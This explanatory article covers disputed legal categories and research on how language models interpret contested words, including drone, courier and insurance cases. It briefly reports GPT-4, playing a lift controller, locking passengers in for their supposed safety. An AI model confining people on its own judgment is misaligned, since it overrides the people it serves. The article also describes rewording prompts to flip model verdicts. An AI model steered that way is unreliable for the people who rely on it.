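# How AI systems should handle disputed legal and social categories

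## Why the boundaries of legal and social categories are disputed

Legal and social categories, such as "employee", "vehicle", "security" and "aircraft", are the classes into which laws and customs sort people, things and acts. A category's extension is the set of things it covers. People dispute a category's extension when they agree on the facts about something but disagree on whether the category covers it. Such disputes are old, but new products and ways of working keep creating them, and people now take them to AI systems as well as to lawyers and officials. A category is contested for a kind of case when people with reasonable grounds disagree about whether it applies and no body with authority has settled the matter for the purpose at hand.

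A user might ask a chatbot, "I deliver food through an app. Am I an employee?" A plain "yes" could lead the courier to count on a minimum wage that no tribunal in that country would award, while a plain "no" could lead them to drop a good claim. The answer depends on where and when the courier works, how the company assigns and pays for jobs, and which law is being applied, since a tax office, a labour board and an accident insurer may each use its own test. Even with all these facts, a careful lawyer might have to reply that no court or legislature has decided the point.

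### Open texture

No definition decides every future case in advance. Philosophers call this open texture, a term from Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945). Waismann's first example is a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or the first of a new species, and the way English speakers have used the word "cat" so far doesn't determine which. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say more exactly that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*.

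Waismann thought even "gold" had open texture, because chemists might one day find a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Many later philosophers disagree. They think "gold" refers to a natural kind, so science will eventually settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they find it intuitive that words for artifacts, such as "car" and "house", have open texture. "Employee" and "security" seem closer to "house" than to "gold", since no laboratory test could show whether a courier is an employee.

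Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Philosophical Investigations* in 2025, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because more facts help only with questions of knowledge. If a person cannot classify a courier because she has not seen the contract, reading it may settle the question. If she has read it and the word "employee" still does not decide the case, more facts will not help.

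Open texture often becomes apparent when features that used to occur together no longer do. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child and usually raised it. Reproductive medicine made it possible for three different women to fill these roles. It is then fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word's meaning was never settled for such cases. Similarly, the typical employee worked fixed hours under a supervisor, with the firm's tools, for a wage, but app work has only some of these features.

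### The core and the fringe

The best-known legal treatment of the problem is in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, where the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to communicate, and that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, because a deduction can start only after someone has decided whether roller skates count as a vehicle, and that person has to take responsibility for the decision.

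Hart was replying to the American legal realists, who he thought overstated the law's uncertainty. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought they had spent too long on hard appeal cases and had mistaken them for the whole of the law. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had warned that cases which reach a court are as untypical of disputes in general as sleeping sickness is of normal life. Famous boundary disputes are untypical in the same way, since most uses of "employee" or "vehicle" raise no doubt. A chatbot that hedged about whether a salaried hospital nurse is an employee would be creating false balance by presenting a settled question as an open one.

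Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that lawmakers cannot settle every case by writing more detailed rules. They do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, so their aims are also partly unformed. In his example, the people who banned vehicles from a park had chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car must therefore choose between those two interests. Bix (1991) points out in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* that Hart considered this an advantage, because it lets officials interpret a rule sensibly in situations that lawmakers never foresaw.

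Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, disputed the claim that a rule has a core of clear cases. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that a rule against vehicles in the park covered this one. He concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing what it is for. One can accept much of this and still believe in the core, because for nearly every truck that drives up to the gate, the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and the purpose of the rule lead to the same result. The memorial is an unusual case in which they lead to different results.

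Philosophers of law also disagree about how judges decide borderline cases. Hart held that judges have discretion in these cases because the law doesn't settle them. Ronald Dworkin held that there is almost always a right answer, which judges must work out from the law's deeper principles. This disagreement matters less to the courier than it might seem, because even if Dworkin is right that the correct answer exists before the ruling, competent lawyers still disagree about what it is.

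### Ambiguity and vagueness

Ambiguity and vagueness are two familiar kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and vague when it has one meaning with no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "harmful" as an example of ambiguity, since it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall" as an example of vagueness. Everyone knows that "tall" refers to height, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, and speakers will disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall.

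Grammar can produce ambiguity too. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) discusses a notice inviting applications from "individuals with a degree in law and in computing". The notice may require both degrees or accept either one, and a more precise definition of "degree" would not settle which.

When a word is ambiguous, an AI system should ask which meaning is intended or answer separately for each. If the word is vague, the system should describe the clear cases on both sides and place the doubtful cases between them. Many words need both treatments. "Employee" can mean one thing in tax law and another in labour law, and some working arrangements are borderline under each meaning.

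Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can remove or at least reduce vagueness by agreeing on a sharper rule. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he measures 1.835 metres or more. Nobody can write a rule that does the same for open texture, because nobody knows in advance which cases will raise doubt. A statute that defined "vehicle" by weight and number of wheels would settle whether bicycles and prams count, but it might still leave readers unsure about a machine that hovers.

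### One thing, several categories

People usually go to court over whether something belongs in a category because of the consequences that follow. In the United States, an employee is generally entitled to a minimum wage, while an independent contractor is not. A company that sells a security to the public must usually register the offer and disclose information about its business and finances. The owner of an aircraft must comply with rules on registration, airspace and who may fly it.

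A category's boundaries may differ from one use to another because the consequences differ. Shapiro and Roberts observe that a cook puts tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist has more reason to put them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a legal example, the English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951). Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind his tractor. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed because the regulations existed partly to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry. The encyclopedia adds that if another statute had taxed vehicles, the question would have been different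 and might have had a different answer.

A case from American employment law is closer to the courier example. In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), a trucking company had classified its apprentice drivers as independent contractors, and the drivers complained that they had not received the minimum wage. The company wanted private arbitration, but the federal arbitration statute of 1925 exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that in 1925 the phrase ordinarily meant any agreement to perform work. The exemption therefore covered contractors as well as employees, as *Supreme Court Hands Victory to Workers* explained on JD Supra. A driver can thus have a "contract of employment" under the arbitration statute without being an "employee" under a wage law.

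Hart warned against assuming that a word must have the same meaning everywhere in the law. He called the result the jurists' "heaven of concepts", a mocking phrase he had borrowed. Anyone who answers questions quickly will be strongly tempted to make that assumption. A hundred texts that classify couriers as contractors for tax purposes give a chatbot little evidence about whether couriers may form a union.

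### How boundaries get settled

Interpretive authority is the recognised power to settle, for some purpose, what a category covers. Legislatures, courts and agencies hold it in different degrees, and all three shaped the meaning of "employee" in American labour law. In the 1940s the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees collective bargaining, found that the "newsboys" who sold papers on the streets of Los Angeles were employees of the publishers. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the finding in *NLRB v. Hearst Publications, Inc* (1944). It held that the meaning of "employee" in the labour relations act depended not only on classifications made for other purposes but also on the act's history and aims and the economic facts of the relationship. Congress then amended the act through the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to exclude independent contractors, which Judge Friendly later described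 in *Lorenz Schneider Co Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* as a reaction to *Hearst*. After that change, an answer that relied on *Hearst* alone would have been out of date.

Outside the law, nobody has comparable power over ordinary words, and usage changes slowly. Shapiro and Roberts list several ways speakers deal with a new case. They may come to agree that the word covers it or that it doesn't, start using the word in two senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The boundaries remain somewhat open after any of these changes.

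Lawmakers do not always want a sharp boundary. A speed limit is precise, but traffic law also needs a rule against careless driving, because people drive badly in more ways than a legislature could list. Hart gives the example of a statute that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work and leaves an agency to fill in the details for each trade. Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, argues that legislators sometimes do better to pass a vague law and let agencies and courts handle borderline cases as they arise than to draw a crude line or work out a complicated precise one. He is replying to the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who denies that vagueness helps to delegate power at all. But Asgeirsson also thinks that admirers of vague law overstate its benefits, because courts often have no special insight into what a body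 of law is for, and it is hard to predict whether uncertainty about liability will make people more careful.

When legislators leave a word open for an official to interpret, anyone who fixes its meaning beforehand takes over the official's job. AI designers faced this problem long before chatbots. Janeček and Sartor describe the legal expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s, which applied rules that engineers had written by hand. An engineer could have the program ask the park officer whether the device at the gate was a vehicle, or could add a rule that every bicycle is one. An engineer who added the rule took over the officer's decision about what "vehicle" meant, and it became hard to let in a small boy with the bicycle he got for Christmas. A chatbot that gives thousands of couriers the same unqualified answer has a similar effect, even if no engineer wrote such a rule.

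### Drones, tokens and couriers

Small drones are one recent invention that often comes up in disputes over legal categories. Lawmakers wrote most aviation rules assuming a pilot would be on board. Small drones fly without one, so people have asked whether they are "aircraft" or something closer to models or toys.

A crypto token is a digital unit, recorded on a shared ledger, that its holders can trade. Some buyers want to use it on a computer network. Others hope its promoters will make it more valuable, and that hope is a reason to call the token a "security".

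A gig worker takes short jobs through an app, often choosing when to work and which jobs to accept, as a contractor would. But the company may set the pay and close the worker's account, as an employer might.

A model asked about any of these categories should defer to the reading of whoever has authority over the category for the purpose at hand, even where it could argue for another. Where nobody with authority has decided, it should say that the answer is uncertain and set out the readings that reasonable people hold. It should also consider jurisdiction, the territory or legal system whose rules govern the case. The courier did not mention a country, so the model should ask for one or state which country it is assuming.

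## What language models do when a word's reach is disputed

The best-known attempt to settle a disputed word by asking a chatbot comes from an American insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). An Alabama landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's back yard, a child was later hurt on it, and the family sued him. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him, arguing that installing a trampoline was not landscaping. The federal appeals court ruled for the insurer without deciding what the word meant, because the landscaper had stated in his application, which was part of the policy, that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the word's meaning.

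Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", or what a competent speaker would take the word to mean. ChatGPT described it as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT replied that it could count as part of it, since it changes how a yard looks and how people use it. Google's Bard gave broadly similar answers.

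Newsom trusted such answers mainly because of the training data. Language models learn from text that runs, as he put it, from Hemingway novels to gossip rags, so he thought they could predict how people ordinarily use words. They are also cheaper and easier to use than surveys, and unlike dictionaries they take context into account. But he had reservations. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and their training data leaves out offline speech, including the usage of people who write little online. Lawyers might hunt for a favourable answer or try to manipulate the models, and he did not want machines to replace judges. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) quotes his conclusion on whether models might help to interpret legal texts: "a pretty firm 'maybe.'" In a second case later in 2024, *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether threatening someone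 with a gun counts as having "physically restrained" them. Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and suggested that models could play an "auxiliary role" beside dictionaries.

ChatGPT's definition of landscaping would cover almost anything someone installs in a yard for a practical purpose, including a satellite dish. It reads like a dictionary entry and may be one. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) suspect that when a model explains a word, it draws more on what people have written about the word, in dictionaries, textbooks and forums, than on how people use it. If so, the size of the training data is a weaker argument than Newsom thought.

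### Changing the wording of the question

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested Newsom's worry about manipulation. They slightly edited his questions about landscaping and physical restraint, looking for versions that would produce the opposite answer, and found some without much trouble. The exercise used only two questions and edits chosen to get a particular result, so it shows that manipulation is possible but not how often an innocent rewording would change the answer.

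Jonathan Choi looked for that effect on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, then measured how probable the tested models made one reading relative to the other. The results shifted considerably with the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of turning a model's output into a verdict. However, Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the machine-written paraphrases changed more than the style of the question.

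In their own study, which controlled the wording more tightly, Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to car "accessories", and the question is whether that includes a satellite navigation unit that was in the car during an accident. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some wordings asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the policy did *not* cover it, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. Fourteen of the models had openly available weights and came from the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much older GPT-2. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.

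Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios under nine wordings, and the verdict stayed the same under all nine in only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs. For the larger Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, the likelihood of finding coverage shifted by 44 to 46 percentage points when the statement put to them changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered". Three small models gave the same verdict for all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they were hardly responding to the scenarios.

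The figure of nine in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they are, because a single deviation across the nine wordings counts as a failure. One of those wordings, whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, is hard for people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios, but under all nine in only five. The human participants in the original survey did not answer all nine versions, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. Still, people with a stake in the answer rarely phrase their questions neutrally. A courier who writes "I'm not really an employee, am I?" should get the same account of the law as one who asks "Am I an employee?"

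Newer models seem to be steadier. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) ran a follow-up with GPT-5, using similar scenarios and new human answers. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step before answering, changes in wording affected its answers relatively little, but they still did not track the human answers well. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial models with a reasoning step which side should win a legal case, and found that the same model could give different answers to an identical prompt. This is a harder test than a question about one word because it involves every issue in the case.

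GPT-4 and the Llama 3 models are several generations old by late 2026, and current models may not share their instability. However, high scores on newer legal benchmarks do not show that the problem has gone away. LegalReasonBench, from the company micro1, tests long legal workflows on the premise that lawyers largely agree about the reasoning required, which they do not when a category is disputed.

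### Matching human readers

A model's answers could be consistent and still not match how people use a word. To check, Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with survey answers that Waldon and others had collected from more than 1,300 American native speakers, about 30 for each scenario. For each scenario, they calculated Δ, the probability that the model assigned to "covered" minus the probability it assigned to "not covered". If a model reflected human opinion perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5Δ + 0.5, so a Δ of 1 would mean that everyone answered "covered" and a Δ of 0 would mean an even split.

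The best match came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question, where Δ explained 60% of the variation in the human answers (R² = 0.60). The best Llama result was 0.52, and models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did much worse. With a cut-off chosen using the human data, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". Some of the wrong predictions were far from the human answers. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured coverage.

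Eric Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, got a similar figure but drew a more favourable conclusion. He used questions from American cases that depended on the ordinary meaning of a text. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez found that the judges in those cases, using dictionaries and rules of interpretation, had predicted the linguistic consensus about as well as the AI models did. His conclusion gets some support from an experiment on Hart's hypothetical ban on vehicles in a park, described in Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects were "vehicles", and its answers aligned reasonably well with those of human respondents.

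The two sides nearly agree about GPT-4's accuracy but disagree about what to compare it with. Martínez compares it with judges. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Accuracy is also a flawed measure for contested categories. If 55% of people call something landscaping and 45% do not, a model that answers "yes" matches the majority and gets full marks, but anyone who relies on that answer will not learn that people are divided.

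### The case for asking a model

*Generative Interpretation* (2023), a paper on contracts by the American law professors Arbel and Hoffman, makes the fullest case for using models. Judges who rely on their own sense of a phrase are prone to false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that other people read it the same way. Surveys could correct for this but are rarely practical in an ordinary lawsuit. A model is cheap, and Arbel and Hoffman think it only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives.

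Arbel and Hoffman tested versions of GPT, LLaMA and Claude on disputes that courts had already decided. One concerned a royalty agreement with Duke Ellington that mentioned the publisher's "other affiliates". The models interpreted this phrase to include affiliates formed after the signing, whereas New York's highest court had held that it did not. Arbel and Hoffman also used embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how close their meanings are. In an insurance contract, "heavy rainfall" was closer to "flood" than "burst pipe" was. This closeness roughly measures how well each event fits the word, but it cannot establish how close an event must be for the insurer to have to pay.

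Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, re-ran experiments by advocates of the method and found the results brittle and often arbitrary, a problem they call a reliability gap. Their deeper objection is that even a consistent answer might not measure what it is supposed to, which they call an epistemic gap. Advocates point to the size of the training data, statistics about the outputs, how persuasive the answers sound and the predictability of algorithms. The three argue that none of these shows that the output is a sound reading of a legal text. They think no experiment could show it either, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning."

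Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, answer that challenge by testing predictions against known answers. They took signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which the term would matter. Readers then predicted what the contract provided. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the changes implied, and accuracy fell when they withheld the contract. The models were therefore using the text, although Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how such deals work. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time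 when it was unusual, still better than any human group.

This is strong evidence that models can recover an agreement from partial text, but much weaker evidence about contested categories. A hidden term has a right answer because the parties wrote one. Arbel and Hoffman accept that where parties left a point open because they could not agree, there is no shared intention to recover, and they call such silences "true gaps". A legislature that never considered app-based couriers, or considered them and could not agree, has left such a gap in the word "employee". A model can estimate what most lawmakers, judges or speakers would say about whether couriers are employees, but there is no hidden clause to check the estimate against.

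The critics' results are compatible with a modest version of the proposal. One answer to one question, as in *Snell*, deserves little weight because a different wording might have produced a different answer. Many answers collected from several models, using several wordings, are better evidence of how people tend to use a word, provided nobody picks the wordings after seeing the results. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracting parties could name a model in advance, in a "choice of model" clause, as they do with governing law. The clause would stop either side from picking a favourable model after a dispute begins, but they could still argue over how to phrase the question.

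### When the prompt supplies the law

Models behave differently when they are given a legal authority than when they must rely on a general sense of a word. Posner and Saran tested this with a war crimes appeal about whether "aiding and abetting" includes help that was not specifically directed at the crimes. Earlier researchers had given the case to 31 US federal judges, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran ran it 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. Overall, GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, much as a group of law students had done.

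*Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a dispute over a road accident with links to two American states. Human judges followed the law more often when it was a rule than when it was an open-ended standard. GPT followed both equally often, and it complied at least as often as the judges in every condition. Such consistency is welcome when a court has settled the point. But a precedent may fit a new case badly, and the judges' departures from precedent may partly reflect judgment about when it fits, as well as bias.

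Following authority can also lead models astray when the authority is unsound. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports an index of how well models' knowledge survived misleading legal material. Meta's Llama-3.1 scored 78.2%, while GPT-OSS 120B, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 43.1%. The suggested explanation is that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning tend to build on whatever the prompt supplies and seldom question it. If that is right, a user who pastes in an overruled case about couriers may get a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

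### Ambiguity collapse

All these tests measure how good a model's single answer is, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask whether it should give a single answer at all. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people normally work out what the term should mean. The definition covers both ambiguous and vague terms, but not words such as "bank", where the context makes one sense clearly correct. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue, so ChatGPT's output in effect determined what the phrase covered.

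People and institutions also choose between interpretations all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not object to every such choice. They think models are different because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, because users tend to treat a polished reply as final, and because there is usually no named author to challenge or court to appeal to. They sort the resulting risks into three levels:

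- **Process.** People lose the chance to work through a question themselves. A Khan Academy tutoring chatbot told a student what the green light in *The Great Gatsby* represents, as if this famously open symbol had one meaning.
- **Output.** The model's own criteria replace the user's without anyone noticing. An employer might describe the ideal candidate in broad terms and get back a ranked shortlist that rests on the software's idea of who is "qualified".
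- **Ecosystem.** Interpretations become more uniform across society. When users ask for "prominent figures" in various fields, models name the same small group of people across languages.

The paper is conceptual and gathers examples from other work, so it doesn't estimate how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does. Patel and colleagues measured some of the uniformity. They put 25 questions to 500 people and to 26 models from six companies. The questions were about quantities that the law might have to judge, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave a "reasonable" figure, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' typical answers usually fell within the range of the human ones, but the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually more uniform. When the question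 was a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while people's answers varied widely. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice.

Studies that look only at typical answers can easily miss this loss of variety. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced some surprising human patterns, such as giving more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits when judging whether someone was careless. A model can reproduce an average tendency like this and still understate how much people disagree.

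On some questions, even the typical answers of people and models differed widely. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. Ninety days is also the standard removal period in US immigration law, and many American tenancy laws require 24 hours' notice. The models may therefore have been recalling rules, perhaps those of one country, while people reported their own sense of what was fair. Patel and colleagues make the related point that models sometimes treat a variable standard as a fixed rule. If that happened here, the remedy would be to have the model state whether it is reporting a rule or judging what is fair.

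Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this convergence to pressures in how companies train, align and deploy the systems and in how people use them. Patel and colleagues suggest more specific causes. Training rewards a model for capturing the most common patterns in its data, which favours a small set of likely answers. Different companies also use overlapping text from the web, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning methods, so separately built models can end up with the same habits. These explanations are plausible, but the survey was not designed to test them. Making models reason for longer may not help. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing human data annotators with reasoning models where disagreement among the annotators matters.

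The design of the experiments also forces some of the collapse into a single answer. Purushothama and colleagues asked the models for a yes or a no, although people in the original survey could also answer "can't decide". Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning. These instructions leave no room to answer that the question is open, so a different kind of test is needed to find out whether models would give that answer if allowed. In *Snell*, ChatGPT replied that installing a trampoline "can be considered" landscaping, which hinted at another view but did not explain what that view was or who might hold it.

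### Models that interpret their own rules

AI companies face the same problem when they write rules for their own systems. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. A model criticises and revises its draft answers using those principles. A model later judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and these judgments become training data. Many of the principles are as open-textured as legal terms. One is to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and another developer might write "minimize harm" without saying which kinds of harm count.

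*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 changes its reading of "harm" while the rule it applies stays the same. GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them any longer would do more harm than good.

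He and colleagues then took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a panel of models judge whether responses complied with various principles. The models disagreed more when a principle was open to interpretation. They measured this disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and highest when they split evenly. If ten models answer a yes-or-no question, a five-to-five split has an entropy of 1 bit and a nine-to-one split about 0.47. Two remedies borrowed from law significantly reduced the disagreement. One was to rewrite the ambiguous principles, as an agency clarifies a statute by issuing regulations. The other was to tell the models which method of interpretation to use, as the canons of statutory construction guide courts.

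He and colleagues mostly treat the disagreement as a defect. If two judges read a principle differently, the model in training gets contradictory signals, and its behaviour may become unpredictable in the situations the developers wrote the principle for. Courts limit such differences through precedent, appeals and records of what legislators intended, but the training process has no equivalent. He and colleagues accept that broad wording can be useful when the future is uncertain, but they think it is risky without such institutions.

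Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who use constitutional training as one of their case studies, give grounds for another explanation of a split panel. Reasonable people also disagree about what counts as harm, so the models may be reflecting a real division of opinion. Rewriting the principle until they agree would then make a choice about values look like a technical improvement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a reading is right, because the models gave such similar answers to Patel's questions.

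Both readings can be correct, for different principles. If a rule forbids a model from helping to build a weapon, its developers have good reason to want every judge to apply it the same way. But when judges split over whether blunt criticism of someone's novel is "harmful", more consistency is not obviously an improvement. The entropy score measures only how far the judges disagree, so it cannot distinguish the two situations. Someone has to read the cases on which they split and decide whether the rule needs a clearer definition or should stay open. If the developers do choose one meaning of "harm", they can publish the choice and their reasons so that people who would have chosen differently can challenge them.

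## Telling an open question from a settled one

People or models may disagree about whether a category applies because no court has decided the point, because the question left out an important fact, or because some of the answers are wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which of these is the reason. Six situations can look alike but need different replies. The table illustrates them with questions that a drone or kite owner in the United States might ask.

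| Situation | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are missing | "Do I need a licence to fly my drone?", from someone who has not mentioned whether the flight is for work or for fun | Ask, or answer for each case |
| The model does not know the law | "Can I fly in my town's park?", when the town has a bylaw that the model has never seen | Admit this and suggest where to look |
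| The law is unsettled | "Can I keep drones out of the air just above my garden?" | Describe the competing readings |
| The law is settled but politically disputed | "Do hobbyists really have to register?" | State the rule and discuss its merits separately |
| The law has just changed, or a change is pending | "Can my company fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without special permission?" | Give the rule in force, with a date, and mention the proposal |
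| The law is settled differently for different purposes | "Does my kite count as an aircraft?" | Answer separately for each purpose |

The most harmful mistake is for a model to treat its own ignorance of the law as evidence that the law is unsettled. Someone told that nobody has decided the question has no reason to look up the answer, as they could if the model had said it didn't know. A model should therefore conclude that the law is unsettled only after it has established the facts, the place, the purpose and the date, and has searched for a decision by someone with authority. If a search that ought to have found such a decision finds none, the question is probably open.

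### How a drone became an aircraft

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures for a paying customer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alleged that he had flown it through a tunnel with vehicles inside and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. It demanded a $10,000 penalty under a regulation against operating "an aircraft" carelessly or recklessly.

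Patrick Geraghty, the administrative law judge who heard Pirker's appeal, threw out the penalty in March 2014. The FAA had published voluntary safety guidelines for "model aircraft" in 1981, and Geraghty inferred that the agency regarded models as a separate class. He reasoned that if models counted as aircraft, anyone who threw a paper plane or a balsa glider would be operating an aircraft.

The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reversed the judge's decision that November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The board relied on the statute, which defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in ..." This definition does not mention size or require a pilot on board. Pirker argued that people "use" an aircraft in order to fly, so an aircraft must carry someone. The board replied that a drone's operator also uses it for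 flight, and that the 1958 version of the definition had expressly included devices "hereafter invented". It then sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly.

The board also pointed out that kites and moored balloons count as aircraft, even though the general operating rules exclude them and other rules cover them. So something can be an aircraft without every aircraft rule applying to it.

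In 2015 the FAA required the owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. John Taylor, who flew model aircraft, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017). He won because section 336 of a 2012 statute barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft, which the statute defined as "unmanned aircraft" flown for recreation within the operator's sight. The court did not hold that drones are not "aircraft". Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, added that Congress was free to change the law and took no position on whether it should. Congress restored the registration rule later that year.

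Taylor went back to the same court to challenge the FAA's 2016 operating rules for small drones. This time he argued that recreational models are "not aircraft at all". The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018). Chief Judge Merrick Garland called it a counterintuitive reading of the older definition at best, and found that the 2012 statute directly contradicted it. Congress repealed section 336 later in 2018.

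### False balance

It is now settled that American aviation regulators may treat a drone as an aircraft. Congress wrote a definition broad enough to include drones and later referred to them as "unmanned aircraft". The FAA regulates them on that basis, and a federal appeals court rejected the contrary reading. A chatbot that replies "some experts consider drones aircraft, while others see them as toys" creates false balance.

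A model can easily mistake a settled question for an open one because there is plenty of text on both sides. News stories from early 2014 reported that a judge had found a drone not to be an aircraft, and stories from 2017 reported that a hobbyist had beaten the FAA in court. A model trained on these stories may treat the two sides as equal, although one of them lost. "Contested" would have been a fair answer between March and November 2014, when the appeal was pending. A model can still mention that dispute if it also gives the outcome.

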